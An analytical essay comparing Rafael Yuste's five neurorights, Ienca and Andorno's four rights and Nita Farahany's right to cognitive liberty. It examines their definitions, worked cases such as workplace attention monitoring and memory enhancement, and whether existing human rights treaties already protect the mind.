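# Rafael Yuste's five neurorights compared with Ienca and Andorno's four rights and Nita Farahany's cognitive liberty

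## Which rights did Yuste propose, and which did Ienca and Andorno?

Neurorights are rights meant to protect the human brain and mind against the misuse of neurotechnology, which is any device or method that records, interprets or alters brain activity. The term covers two approaches. Some advocates want new human rights, while others think that courts and treaty bodies can derive the same protection from existing rights. The best-known proposals differ in how many rights they include. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, calls for five. The ethicist Marcello Ienca and the jurist Roberto Andorno proposed four in 2017. The legal scholar Nita Farahany argues for one, a right to cognitive liberty, meaning a person's control over their own brain and mental experience.

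Electroencephalography (EEG) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) both record from outside the head. EEG picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, while fMRI tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of which brain regions are working. Neither reads thoughts directly, so researchers infer what task a person is doing by comparing the patterns that go with different tasks. Ienca and Andorno's *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017) describes an early experiment in which volunteers secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers. The scientists identified the intention from brain activity 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Implants do far better. In 2023 a University of California team decoded speech from a paralysed patient's brain at 78 words a minute and used it to drive an animated avatar,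 according to Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026).

Other devices alter brain activity. The Brain and the Chip's *Poster Abstracts* (2026) include a study of a blind participant with an implant in the visual cortex. Electrical stimulation there can produce phosphenes, which are points of light seen without light reaching the eye. The steadiness of the participant's eyes predicted whether the phosphenes appeared.

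A human right can be absolute or relative. An absolute right has no exceptions. No emergency justifies torture or slavery, for example, and international law also treats freedom of thought as absolute. A relative right, such as privacy, can be restricted if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 UN treaty, contains both kinds, including privacy (Article 17) and freedom of thought (Article 18). Anyone who proposes a right over the mind has to decide which kind it resembles, because a judge might authorise a police brain scan that interferes only with privacy, but nobody can authorise one that interferes with freedom of thought.

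### Yuste: from four priorities to five rights

Yuste came to neurorights through experiments on mice. About ten years ago, his laboratory trained mice to drink from a spout when stripes on a screen moved up and down, and to stop when the stripes moved from side to side. The team used a laser system to record brain activity through the skull and worked out which neurons in the visual cortex fired for each pattern. Then they turned the screen off and used a second, holographic laser to activate the same neurons. By Yuste's account in Huxiu, the mice licked as if the stripes were there, with the same number of licks, duration and delay before they started.

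Yuste concludes that a mouse cannot tell the implanted image from a real one. But his team measured licking, and the mice had only two patterns to tell apart, so the experiment is better evidence of control over a trained response than of what a mouse sees.

Yuste told La Prensa in *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología* (August 2026) that the celebration in the laboratory gave way to worry the same evening. He thought somebody else could use these methods to turn people into puppets. He calls this his Oppenheimer moment, and it led him to the Morningside Group and to the NeuroRights Foundation, which he heads. In his 2025 book, quoted by datos.gob.es (2026), he argues that a technology able to measure and change brain activity will sooner or later decipher and alter mental activity too. Since at least 2021, he has put it roughly as "Today in mice, tomorrow in humans." The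 case for acting early depends on this forecast.

The Morningside Group brought together neuroscientists, clinicians, ethicists and engineers, including people from Google and the neurotechnology start-up Kernel. It met at Columbia in May 2017. Yuste, Goering and Agüera y Arcas published the group's conclusions in *Nature* that November as *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (2017), which named four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. They mostly recommended ordinary regulation.

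Yuste and his colleagues wrote that citizens should have a right to keep their neural data (data recorded from a person's nervous system) private, and that not sharing should be the default. They also wanted strict rules on the sale of neural data, modelled on the laws against selling organs. These rules would limit people's freedom to sell their own data. On agency and identity, they cited a man who had used a brain stimulator against depression for seven years and had begun to wonder whether remarks he regretted came from the device, his illness or something deeper in himself. The word "neurorights" occurs only in this part of their article, where it refers to clauses protecting identity and agency that they wanted states to add to international treaties.

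Yuste and his colleagues worried that augmentation, the use of neurotechnology to raise healthy people's abilities, could set off an arms race. They mentioned unequal access but asked for limits: guidelines on which enhancing technologies anyone may use and in what settings, with stringent control of military uses. Martineau presented the point the same way in *Experts Call for Ethics Rules to Protect Privacy, Free Will*, Columbia's notice of the article. To address bias, Yuste and his colleagues recommended that countermeasures become the norm in machine learning and that likely users, especially marginalised ones, have a say in the design of devices.

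The five rights came later. In 2021 Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, in *It's Time for Neuro-Rights*, gave each a one-clause definition:

- identity is the ability to control one's physical and mental integrity;
- agency is "the freedom of thought and free will to choose one's own actions";
- mental privacy is the ability to keep thoughts protected against disclosure;
- fair access to mental augmentation means a just distribution, across the population, of the benefits of improved senses and mental capacity;
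- protection from algorithmic bias means that technologies do not insert prejudices.

Their examples are clearer than their definitions. Primary schools in China reportedly required pupils to wear headsets that recorded their concentration, and the results went to teachers and parents without the child's consent. This example concerns mental privacy. A hiring algorithm that misreads an applicant's brain data and rejects her would fall under algorithmic bias.

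Between 2017 and 2021, the focus of Yuste's proposals shifted from restraining augmentation to sharing it out. The two aims are compatible, since a state could ban some enhancements and distribute the rest fairly. But a right to fair access assumes that enhancement will go ahead, which the 2017 article had left open.

The wording of the other rights has also changed. In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), the legal scholar and philosopher Jan-Christoph Bublitz reproduced the version then on the website of Yuste's NeuroRights Initiative. In that version, the right to identity forbids technology to disrupt "the sense of self". Agency has become a right to free will, which gives individuals ultimate control over their decisions "without unknown manipulation from external neurotechnologies". Mental privacy covers any data obtained by measuring neural activity. Bublitz complained that the Initiative had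 published no papers elaborating the rights, only brief statements and interviews. The 2021 essay, which describes the rights in single clauses, does little to address this complaint.

Yuste's latest book, *Neuroderechos* (Paidós), appeared on 26 November 2025, and its publisher's description emphasizes mental privacy and identity. His fullest recent statement of the list, in an interview about the book that Pato (2025) quotes in a newspaper column, still includes all five rights. Mental privacy now means that nobody may decode the contents of the mind without consent. Free will is the ability to make decisions without external interference, and identity means that psychological integrity "cannot be altered from the outside". The other two rights are equitable access to enhancement and protection against biased algorithms. Huxiu still counted five rights in September 2026.

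The exact wording may be unreliable where it comes from a translated interview, but some of the differences would matter in a statute. A company that stored raw brain signals without decoding them would infringe the website's version of mental privacy, but arguably not the 2025 version. Read literally, the 2025 right to identity has no exception for consent, so it would prohibit using a brain stimulator to relieve a patient's depression, even at the patient's request. Yuste surely does not intend that, and the 2021 wording avoids the problem by giving people control over their own integrity.

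### Ienca and Andorno: four rights

Ienca and Andorno very probably used the word "neurorights" before Yuste, though the legal scholar Timo Istace credits Yuste with it. They published their journal paper on 26 April 2017, more than six months before the *Nature* article, but in it they wrote of "neuro-specific" rights. The shorter word appears in *A new category of human rights*, an undated BioMed Central blog post in which they presented the paper and announced "new human rights that we call neurorights". In *On Neurorights*, Ienca (2021) dates the post to April 2017 and claims the first use of the term. He has a stake in that claim, but the post introduces the paper as new, which fits his dating. Ienca grants that the *Nature* article had more influence on public opinion and legislation, through Yuste's advocacy.

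Their method also differed from Yuste's. They went through existing human rights one at a time, asked where neurotechnology would strain them, and proposed either a wider reading or a new right. (Whether the gaps they found are real, and whether new rights would cheapen the old ones, is a separate dispute.)

Ienca and Andorno took the first of their four rights, cognitive liberty, from earlier writers. Bublitz had defined it as both a right to use neurotechnology on one's own mind and a right to refuse it. Ienca and Andorno confined themselves to the right to refuse coercive uses, but in the BioMed Central post, cognitive liberty covers free and competent decisions about neurotechnology generally, especially the decision to refuse it. They also thought that a right to refuse would not be enough, because people can refuse only what they notice, and somebody could record or alter their brain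 activity without coercing them or making them aware of it.

Ienca and Andorno also propose a right to mental privacy. Ordinary data protection covers information that has already left a person, such as a purchase or a phone number. They argue that information in brain activity is hard to separate from the neural processing that generates it, which they call the "inception problem". Their right therefore covers both the neural activity and recordings of it, including signals outside a person's conscious control. People normally protect their privacy by choosing what to disclose, but they can't filter their brainwaves this way. An EEG recording can even identify the person it came from, much as a fingerprint does. Stealing stored recordings from a company's server also violates the right, even without direct access to the person's brain.

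Ienca and Andorno do not go as far on mental privacy as the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, who wanted to make the skull "a domain of absolute privacy", closed even to court orders. They see a prima facie case for compulsory brain scans, with a warrant, where there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, because a scan is painless and many countries already compel suspects to undergo genetic testing. They hesitate because of the ban on forced self-incrimination. European human rights law lets the police take blood, which exists independently of the suspect's will, but does not let them force a confession. A memory read from a scan does not clearly fit either category, and Ienca and Andorno leave the matter to public debate. They are similarly tentative about whether their two remaining rights should allow an exception for compulsory treatment of persistent violent offenders. Yuste's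 one-clause definitions do not address whether his rights are absolute.

Mental integrity already exists in law, in Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Ienca and Andorno read that article as concerned mainly with mental health and want to widen it. An act threatens mental integrity, in their sense, if it meets three conditions:

1. it involves direct access to neural signals and manipulation of them;
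2. the person has not given informed consent;
3. it results in physical or psychological harm.

One of Ienca and Andorno's examples is a criminal who overrides the signals between a paralysed user and a brain-controlled wheelchair. Another, still hypothetical in humans, is an attacker who erases a victim's memory of the crime. Their medical example, deep brain stimulation, fits less well. Surgeons implant electrodes that send electrical pulses into the brain, and the treatment can cause apathy, compulsive behaviour or hallucinations. Ienca and Andorno suggest that the right should guard against harm out of proportion to the benefit, but they also say that doctors always obtain consent for the procedure, so it does not meet the second condition.

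Psychological continuity is the most original of the four. It protects a person's identity over time, including the coherence of their habitual thoughts, preferences and choices, against alteration by others without consent, even if the alteration causes no harm. The clinical background is again deep brain stimulation. In one study, more than half of the patients described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery, and one said "I feel like a robot". To illustrate the danger outside medicine, Ienca and Andorno cite an experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in part of the frontal cortex. Participants then reacted more favourably to criticism of their country than people whose brains the researchers had not altered. The experiment hurt nobody, but an authoritarian government might want to use the technique.

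They also apply the right to subliminal advertising, which bypasses a consumer's rational defences without acting directly on neural signals. This stretches the idea, because an advertisement that gets someone to buy one brand instead of another may well be manipulative, but it is hard to see how it interrupts their identity.

A hacked brain implant best shows how these rights differ. Medical researchers have warned that an outsider might take control of a deep brain stimulator, which they call "brainjacking". An attacker who steals information from the device violates mental privacy. One who stops the stimulation, drains the battery, damages tissue or impairs the patient's movement violates mental integrity, because the patient suffers harm. An attacker might also adjust the patient's impulse control, emotions or sense of reward, so that the patient feels perfectly well but wants different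 things. Ienca and Andorno say that psychological continuity is at stake in this case, although no data have leaked and there may be no injury to prove.

Ienca and Andorno list the induction of pain among the effects that can occur without violating mental integrity. But pain is plainly a harm, so by their own three conditions it should count as a violation, as tissue damage does. Their distinction between mental integrity and psychological continuity still holds, since a painless change of preferences falls outside mental integrity. The mistake suggests, however, that much will depend on what a court counts as psychological harm. If an unwanted change of personality is itself harmful, mental integrity already covers most of what psychological continuity was meant to protect.

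### The two lists side by side

Yuste's rights apply differently to the hacked implant, and none of them depends on whether the hack caused harm. The stolen data again fall under mental privacy. Injury and altered personality come under identity, which in 2021 meant control over physical and mental integrity. Altered choices also come under agency.

| What is at stake | Yuste and colleagues (2021) | Ienca and Andorno (2017) | Match |
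|---|---|---|---|
| Access to thoughts or neural data | Mental privacy | Mental privacy | Close; only the 2017 right expressly covers the neural source |
| Control over one's own thought and choices | Agency | Cognitive liberty, as a right to refuse | Partial |
| Harmful manipulation of the brain | Identity | Mental integrity | Partial; only the 2017 right requires harm |
| Alteration of personality or preferences | Identity, agency | Psychological continuity | Partial |
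| Distribution of enhancement | Fair access to mental augmentation | None | None |
| Discrimination by algorithms | Protection from algorithmic bias | None | None |

Ienca made a similar comparison in 2021, grouping the proposals by the older principle each derives from. He found the most agreement on privacy and was most critical of Yuste's "agency". He objected that the 2021 definition conflates agency, freedom of thought and free will, which philosophers distinguish. Agency is a capacity to act, while free will concerns whether people can choose between courses of action at all. He also objected that both describe what people are like, and that it is unclear how an entitlement follows from a description. Ienca was criticising a rival list, but the definition does join the concepts with only an "or". His second objection is weaker. Life is also a fact about people, yet a right to life makes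 sense because it means that others must not take it. A right to agency could similarly mean that others must not interfere with it, which is roughly the meaning of "without external interference" in Yuste's recent wording.

The clearest difference is in the last two rows of the table. Yuste's list includes access to augmentation and protection from algorithmic bias, while Ienca and Andorno's does not, as Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini (2023) also note in *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation*. Both belong to a different branch of justice from the other rights. Mental privacy and mental integrity require others to stay out of a person's mind. Protection from bias concerns discrimination, and an algorithm can discriminate without any brain data. Ienca observes that people already demand the same protection in finance and from chatbots. He classes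 it as a corollary, a condition for securing mental integrity, rather than as a separate right over the mind.

Fair access would require governments to provide enhancement or at least distribute it more evenly. How much it would require is uncertain. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini point out that Yuste and his colleagues never exclude drugs, so the right might extend to a healthy student who takes methylphenidate, a medicine for attention deficit disorder, before an examination. Ienca treats fair access as a precondition of cognitive liberty in its positive sense, the freedom to use neurotechnology on oneself. He and Andorno had set aside that half of cognitive liberty in 2017, so their list included no entitlement to enhancement.

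## Why does Farahany argue for one right to cognitive liberty?

The half of cognitive liberty that Ienca and Andorno set aside, which concerns what people may do to their own minds, had been part of the idea from the start. Richard Boire, a legal theorist, and Wrye Sententia founded the Center for Cognitive Liberty & Ethics in 1999. The center's definition of cognitive liberty, quoted in Scientific American's *New Neurotechnology Is Blurring the Lines around Mental Privacy*, includes a right "to use the full power of his or her mind". By Ienca's account, Boire came to the subject through debates about brain imaging and mind reading, and Sententia through debates about cognitive enhancement. The concept therefore covered both protection from intrusion by others and people's freedom to use and enhance their own minds long before anyone drew up a list of neurorights.

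Sententia (2004), in *Neuroethical Considerations*, defined cognitive liberty as a right to control one's own consciousness and "electrochemical thought process", and thought that almost every other freedom depended on it. Bublitz's 2013 definition covers both using neurotechnology and refusing it.

Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, started from criminal procedure. In 2012 she published two articles on whether the US Constitution's limits on searches and compelled self-incrimination would protect a defendant whose brain the state wanted to examine. In Farahany and Grimm's interview *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), she recalls concluding that they probably would not, because nobody had imagined accessing a person's mental states without that person's participation. Her 2023 book, also called *The Battle for Your Brain*, instead proposes a general human right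 to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences.

### Three parts, one of them absolute

Farahany's right combines self-determination, mental privacy and freedom of thought. Self-determination lets people obtain information about their own brains and change them, whether they sharpen their abilities or dull them with a glass of wine. Mental privacy protects mental activity in general, including moods, attention and automatic reactions. Freedom of thought protects only inner monologue and mental images, which nobody may intercept, manipulate or punish.

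Farahany keeps freedom of thought this narrow because it is absolute. People constantly guess at each other's thoughts and try to change them, and advertisers have long done the same. If an absolute right covered every such attempt, much of ordinary life would violate it. In an interview with Thought Economics, Farahany says she does not want a right that her three-year-old violates by manipulating her for a popsicle. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, took a broader view of freedom of thought in a 2021 report to the General Assembly. Farahany talked to his team while they were writing it, but she prefers to rely mostly on mental privacy, which society can limit when it has a good enough reason.

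The protection a person gets therefore depends heavily on where a mood or a reaction ends and a thought begins. In the book, Farahany cautioned that decoding brain activity was not mind reading. By the time she spoke to Grimm, she no longer believed this, because researchers had used generative AI to decode whole sentences. As decoders improve, more scans will reveal the inner monologue and so fall under the absolute right, including some that a judge might once have allowed because they intruded only on privacy.

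Farahany sets out a test for mental privacy in Duke Law Magazine's *Proposing a right to cognitive liberty*. Anyone who wants access to brain data needs a genuine legal exception, narrowly tailored to a specific purpose, and that purpose must justify the intrusion.

Farahany takes the limit on self-determination from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's actions only to prevent harm to others. She wants the harm to be direct and concrete, because a state could otherwise find some remote social harm in almost anything. Under this test, a parent may not take so many drugs that they cannot look after their child. Farahany is less sure about someone who erases part of their memory and then needs public care for life, and she leaves cases like that to democratic deliberation.

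One of her own examples is hard to reconcile with her test. The drug propranolol may reduce the fear attached to a traumatic memory if a person takes it within 24 hours. A soldier who took it after bombing a civilian site might avoid post-traumatic stress. But if everyone who saw the bombing on the news took it too, society might lose some of its horror of war, which Farahany thinks would be bad for humanity. This harm is worth worrying about, but it is diffuse and speculative. Her test excludes such harms, so she must either loosen it or let people take the drug.

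### A new right and three updates

Farahany argues for both a new right and new readings of existing ones. She explains why in Duke Law's podcast *The Battle for Your Brain*. At first she saw no need for a new right, since human rights law already included privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. She then consulted Larry Helfer, a Duke colleague and member of the Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the ICCPR. Helfer had co-written an article on the difference between recognising a new right and updating existing ones, which used a right to actual innocence as its example.

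In the scheme Farahany settled on, cognitive liberty is the new right, and recognising it would guide how three existing rights are updated. Privacy would expressly include mental privacy, freedom of thought would cover more than religion and belief, and self-determination would belong to individuals as well as peoples. She also values the symbolic effect of a single name for the cause.

Farahany says the practical gain would be a change in the default. Companies now collect what their terms of service allow, and users can opt out if they notice. Under cognitive liberty, companies would have to justify an exception. That would be a large change, but an updated right to privacy could achieve it without a new right. If the committee made all three updates and never mentioned cognitive liberty, people would have nearly the same claims, so the new right is mostly a way to get the updates made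 together.

### Brain data, or any data that reveal the mind?

Farahany objects to the word "neurorights" because, as she told Thought Economics, a person's mental life is partly in their phone, not only in their brain. Several of her examples involve no neurotechnology. Notifications pull people back to an app they meant to close. Facebook changed what users saw in their feeds and measured the effect on their emotions, an experiment she also discusses in Nautilus' *Will neurotech force us to update human rights?* A deepfake might alter a politician's face enough to make voters trust it but too slightly for anyone to notice. Yuste's right to free will, in the version that forbids unknown manipulation by "external neurotechnologies", would cover none of these.

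She makes a similar argument about data. In *Beyond neural data* (2024), Magee, Ienca and Farahany argue that the law should protect "cognitive biometric data", meaning neural data plus data from other bodily sensors that companies could process to infer mental states. Heart rate can indicate emotional arousal, and eye tracking can show what has caught someone's attention. Researchers have used EEG, eye-tracking and heart-rate data to predict sexual orientation, personality traits, drug use and mental health conditions.

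Magee and colleagues also reviewed the privacy policies of seventeen brands that make brain–computer interfaces, virtual- or augmented-reality headsets, or fitness wearables. All the brain-interface and fitness companies collected cognitive biometric data in at least some circumstances. Five of the six headset makers either collected this data or had policies vague enough to permit it. The sixth, Magic Leap, guaranteed that its latest headset processed biometric information on the device by default and that the company never collected it.

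Laws that protect only neural data miss much of this. Colorado's legislators justified their 2024 law by saying that neural data can reveal emotions and mental states. Magee and colleagues point out that eye tracking can too, yet the law protects non-neural biological data only when a company uses it to identify someone.

Co-writing this article was a smaller change of view for Ienca than it seems. In 2021 he had already described the right to mental privacy that he and Andorno proposed as covering information inferred from "proxy data" as well as from neural data. Andorno (2024), in *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework*, a report for the Council of Europe, defines mental privacy as control over one's neural data. So the two now seem to disagree about which data the right they proposed covers.

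Magee and colleagues concede that such a broad category could complicate legislation. They answer that laws on identification, such as those covering fingerprints, also have unclear boundaries, and that regulators could issue guidance on doubtful types of data. This seems a fair answer for heart rate and eye tracking. But the category doesn't cover the whole worry that led Farahany to prefer "cognitive liberty". It includes only data from the body, so it leaves out the clicks and viewing times from which a social media company learns its users' moods.

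Pintarelli and Oxley (2025) also call for protection against inferences across technologies, in an article with the same main title, *Beyond neural data*. Oxley runs Synchron, a brain implant company, so he has a commercial interest in rules that do not single out brain data.

Yuste does single out neural data. He told The Record that the brain generates all mental activity, so anyone who could decode that activity could decode "everything that you are", including memories, imagination and the unconscious. An eye-tracking camera cannot reveal all of this. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste add in *Mental privacy* (2025) that neural data expose involuntary and subconscious activity that people may not recognise in themselves, and can be used to forecast their behaviour and health.

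Szoszkiewicz and Yuste define neural data more broadly than the word "neural" suggests. They include fMRI, although it measures blood flow, and the electrical activity of muscles, because the activity of muscle fibres closely follows that of the nerve cells that drive them. A wristband that detects an intended hand movement therefore collects neural data, while a camera that films the eyes apparently does not. But they also argue that, because thought is inviolable, "the data that can be used to infer it" should have the same protection. Taken literally, this includes eye tracking whenever it reveals a thought, which is close to Farahany's position.

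Farahany has also made Yuste's point. In "The Last Fortress", the first chapter of her Macmillan book, she calls raw brain data "uniquely sensitive" and compares a company that stores them to a friend who borrows a diary to read one passage and secretly copies all of it. This is consistent with her later article, since brain data can be the most sensitive kind without being the only kind that needs protection. The remaining disagreement is about strategy. A law on neural data has a clearer subject, but *Brain Data in Context* (2024) warns that stressing what is distinctive about brain privacy could weaken the push for stronger privacy law in general.

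### An employer who measures attention

Suppose an employer makes office staff wear EEG headsets and scores their attention. Later it replaces the headsets with cameras that track the workers' eyes and produce the same score.

Under Yuste's list, the headset violates the right to mental privacy, as the headsets in Chinese schools did. The camera is harder to classify because the list's wording varies. His 2021 version protects thoughts against disclosure and could be read to cover the camera, but the version on his Initiative's website covers only data obtained by measuring neural activity.

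Two of Ienca and Andorno's rights apply to the headset. Mental privacy covers the recording, and cognitive liberty lets the worker refuse to wear the headset. Once the employer switches to cameras, cognitive liberty no longer protects the worker, because there is no neurotechnology to refuse. Mental privacy still applies on Ienca's reading, but not on Andorno's.

For Farahany the switch makes no difference, because both devices intrude on mental privacy and the employer must justify either one. She doubts that tracking attention is worth doing, since letting the mind wander reduces stress and makes insights more likely. Such a device could also reveal more than attention. Reason's *Who Owns Your Brain Data?*, a review of the book, describes a scenario in which an employee's earbuds show that she is happy with a 2% raise. Her employer was willing to offer up to 10% but no longer needs to.

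Farahany accepts some monitoring. SmartCap sells EEG sensors that fit into hard hats and caps and score the fatigue of truck drivers and miners from 1 to 5. She sees little wrong with this if the employer collects nothing else and uses the score only for safety. She says that if she were the driver, she would prefer the sensor to a camera trained on her face for the whole journey. This is a good argument for her approach, because a law that protected only neural data would encourage employers to use cameras instead.

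Freedom of thought, which Farahany treats as absolute, does not apply to either device, because an attention score does not reveal what a worker is thinking. It probably would apply to some uses of the headset. In The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, she mentions reports of Chinese workers whose headsets recorded their reactions to communist messages.

### A healthy adult who wants a better memory

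Suppose a healthy woman wants a brain stimulator to improve her memory. Ienca and Andorno's list would protect her if someone forced the stimulator on her, but it gives her no right to have one. The list does not forbid the device either, so whether she can have it depends on ordinary law.

Yuste's right to fair access would entitle her to a fair share of whatever enhancement society allows, which might not include the stimulator. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste also suggest treating all neurotechnology, including consumer products, as medical devices. A regulator could then keep the stimulator off the market.

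Farahany protects the choice itself. A state would have to show that the woman was harming others before it could stop her, and on Mill's principle a risk to her own health would not be enough. Farahany distrusts gatekeepers in general. In the book she calls the US Food and Drug Administration's action against the genetic testing company 23andMe "a tragic defeat for patient empowerment".

In his 2024 report, Andorno raises two objections relevant to this freedom. He does not direct them at Farahany, but she had already addressed versions of both.

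His legal objection is that Article 1 of the ICCPR gives self-determination to "all peoples". Its drafters wanted to support national independence during decolonisation, so the article hardly applies to one person's control over her mind. Farahany agreed in Nautilus in 2022 that the existing right is collective. She asked for an individual version because, as she later put it in Duke Law Magazine, self-determination underlies most of human rights law.

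That is a reason to create the right, but it weakens Farahany's claim to be updating an existing one. A court that found a right to enhancement in Article 1 would be changing who holds the right, whereas finding mental privacy in Article 17 applies an old right to new facts. The freedom to alter one's brain is therefore the part of cognitive liberty that most needs a new right. Her claim to be updating existing law is stronger for access to one's own brain data, because she says that international law already recognises a right to obtain information about oneself.

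Andorno also objects to Bublitz's two-sided liberty on grounds of equality. He argues that it would encourage mass enhancement and oblige the state to provide devices to anyone who wanted them. People with enhanced memories would have an unfair advantage in getting jobs, as doped athletes do in sport, and already unequal societies would become more unequal. He therefore prefers to limit cognitive liberty to the right to refuse.

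Farahany rejects the comparison between cognitive enhancement and doping. In passages that Reason quotes, she argues that sports, unlike life, are zero-sum games with arbitrary rules, and that society should celebrate better memory and concentration. She also considers the worry that people will feel pressure to enhance themselves to keep up. She says that banning enhancement for that reason would resemble Kurt Vonnegut's story "Harrison Bergeron", in which the government handicaps the talented until everyone is equal.

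Her reply works for some benefits of memory but not for others. A doctor who remembers more may treat her patients better, and nobody loses. But when two people apply for one job, an advantage for one hurts the other's chances, so the comparison with sport holds.

Andorno's argument has gaps too. A freedom to use something does not normally oblige the state to supply it, although Farahany blurs this when she tells Nautilus that the "positive right" she wants extends to "access to technology". Limiting cognitive liberty to a right to refuse would not prevent inequality either, since rich people could still buy stimulators wherever the law allowed them. It would only leave governments free to intervene. Farahany's right would make intervention harder, because a gradually widening gap between rich and poor is not a direct and concrete harm that any one user causes. A government that wanted to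 delay memory implants until poorer people could afford them, to protect Yuste's right to fair access, would probably have to override her version of cognitive liberty.

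## Do existing human rights already protect the mind?

Farahany hopes that the Human Rights Committee will update three existing rights. Much of what Yuste, Ienca and Andorno want could come about the same way, if existing rights can be interpreted broadly enough. *Minding Rights* (Ligthart, Ienca et al., 2023) distinguishes three positions on this. Some scholars see a gap that only new rights can fill. Others agree that existing rights, as courts and committees now interpret them, offer too little protection, but think that better interpretations would be enough. The third position is that the law is fine as it stands. Hardly anyone argues this in academic writing, although Ligthart, Ienca and their colleagues, who include Andorno, Bublitz and Farahany, often hear it in policy discussions.

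### Seven treaties

The most systematic argument that existing human rights law leaves a gap comes from Yuste's own organisation. In *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*, Genser, Herrmann and Yuste (2022) examined seven UN treaties: the ICCPR, the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and the conventions on torture, disability, racial discrimination, discrimination against women, and children. They sorted the treaties' articles by whether they already protect people against most misuse of neurotechnology, could do so with further interpretation, or do not help. They also judged how well the treaties protect each of Yuste's five rights.

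"International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology" concludes that existing human rights treaties are "ill-equipped to protect neurorights". Of the five neurorights, agency is the best protected, followed by freedom from algorithmic bias, and identity is the least protected. Several treaties mention identity, but neither the treaties nor the committees that interpret them have described what would seriously disrupt a person's sense of self.

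Genser and colleagues take their best example from the torture convention, which counts an act as torture only if it causes severe suffering. If officials forced a brain implant on a suspect to extract a confession, that would be torture, but using a headset that caused no injury or mental suffering might not count as torture, or even as cruel or degrading treatment. Genser and colleagues fear that police would then have a reason to choose the headset. This looks like a gap in the convention, though the ban on forced self-incrimination might still prohibit using the headset this way.

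Genser and colleagues' reading of the ICCPR is less convincing. They want to build on rights such as privacy, which Article 17 protects, but they consider such terms too generic for neurotechnology. They also object that the UN Human Rights Committee's 1993 general comment on Article 18, its authoritative interpretation of that article, does not define "conscience". They conclude that Article 18 leaves a gap where a device interferes with someone's sense of self or free will. But the lack of a definition could also make Article 18 easier to apply to such cases, since they themselves found that broad provisions are easier to extend to neurotechnology than detailed ones.

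Measuring the treaties against Yuste's list also affects the result they got. His right to identity has the least clear meaning of the five, and no treaty could score well on protecting a "sense of self" that nobody has defined.

Their recommendations are more modest than their verdict suggests. They want UN committees to adopt or amend general comments first, and say the UN might add a non-binding declaration. States should consider a new treaty only if gaps remain after that. In practice, this is close to what opponents of new rights want.

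### Thirty user agreements

The Neurorights Foundation also surveyed 30 user agreements from companies that sell neurotechnology directly to consumers. Perseus Strategies' *Neurotechnology and Human Rights* dates the survey, *Safeguarding Brain Data* by Genser, Stephen Damianos and Yuste, to April 2024. Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, reports that 29 of the agreements give the company rights over a customer's data that allow it to sell the data to a third party. Yuste called the agreements "predatory" and said there were no rules.

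This is good evidence that the contracts are bad, but much weaker evidence that a human right is missing. Yuste's right to mental privacy, like Ienca and Andorno's, forbids access without consent, and these customers have consented, at least on paper. A new right would therefore change little unless somebody decided that clicking on a long agreement is not real consent, or that some sales are unlawful whatever the customer agrees to. Legislators can already write either rule into consumer or data protection law. Yuste's own remedy, protecting brain data as strictly as medical data, is such a rule.

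A new human right could still matter indirectly by obliging governments to pass such laws, but the existing right to privacy could support the same obligation.

The survey also suggests that statutes are missing in the United States, where consumer devices are largely unregulated. In the European Union the laws already exist, according to Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer and the author of *Freedom to Think*. She told Spichak that the problem there is enforcement, because "it's very hard to take a tech company to court". Adding another human right would not make such cases easier to bring.

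### Would new rights devalue the old ones?

Human rights lawyers worry about rights inflation, the loss of force that human rights suffer if people attach the label to everything desirable. Ienca and Andorno share the worry and answer it with tests that other scholars had proposed for new rights. In 1984 the international lawyer Philip Alston suggested that a new human right should:

- reflect a fundamentally important social value;
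- be consistent with existing human rights law without merely repeating it;
- be capable of a very high degree of international consensus;
- be precise enough to create identifiable rights and obligations.

The philosopher James Nickel proposes more practical tests. Under them, a right should protect a very important good against a common and serious threat, impose burdens no larger than necessary, and be feasible in most countries.

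Ienca and Andorno believe that their four rights add to existing human rights without causing rights inflation, the weakening of human rights by adding unnecessary ones. They argue that cognitive liberty meets this test because it underlies every other freedom and so cannot be reduced to existing rights. This conclusion doesn't follow, because every other freedom also depends on being alive, yet a second right to life would only repeat the first. Ienca and Andorno also compare cognitive liberty to freedom of thought, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) already protects.

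Ienca and Andorno's argument from genetics is better. The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) recognised a right not to know one's own genetic information, as did a 2003 declaration on genetic data. Someone with a family history of an inherited disease can therefore decline to learn a test result. The international community also adapted older rights, including privacy and protection from discrimination, to genetics. Ienca and Andorno expect human rights law to respond to neuroscience in the same way.

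The genetics precedent shows that a new technology can produce a new right. But these declarations are not binding, and Istace (2025), in *Establishing Neurorights*, describes the 1997 declaration as reaffirming and refining existing principles such as autonomy. A right not to know one's genetic information is easy to understand as an application of autonomy or privacy, so both supporters of new rights and those who think existing rights are enough can cite the genetics case.

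Bublitz applied Alston's criteria to Yuste's five rights in *Novel Neurorights*, and none of them passed:

- **Identity** is too vague. He asks whether disrupting the "sense of self" would include the trauma of refugee children who see their parents drown.
- **Free will** would require courts to choose between theories that philosophers have debated for centuries.
- **Mental privacy** is clear enough but repeats the general right to privacy. Warren and Brandeis's 1890 essay on that right already covered people's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions".
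- **Access to augmentation** lacks international consensus, because people disagree reasonably about nature and the sanctity of the body.
- **Protection from algorithmic bias** is too narrow. It leaves out human bias, and Bublitz thinks it belongs in the wider regulation of AI.

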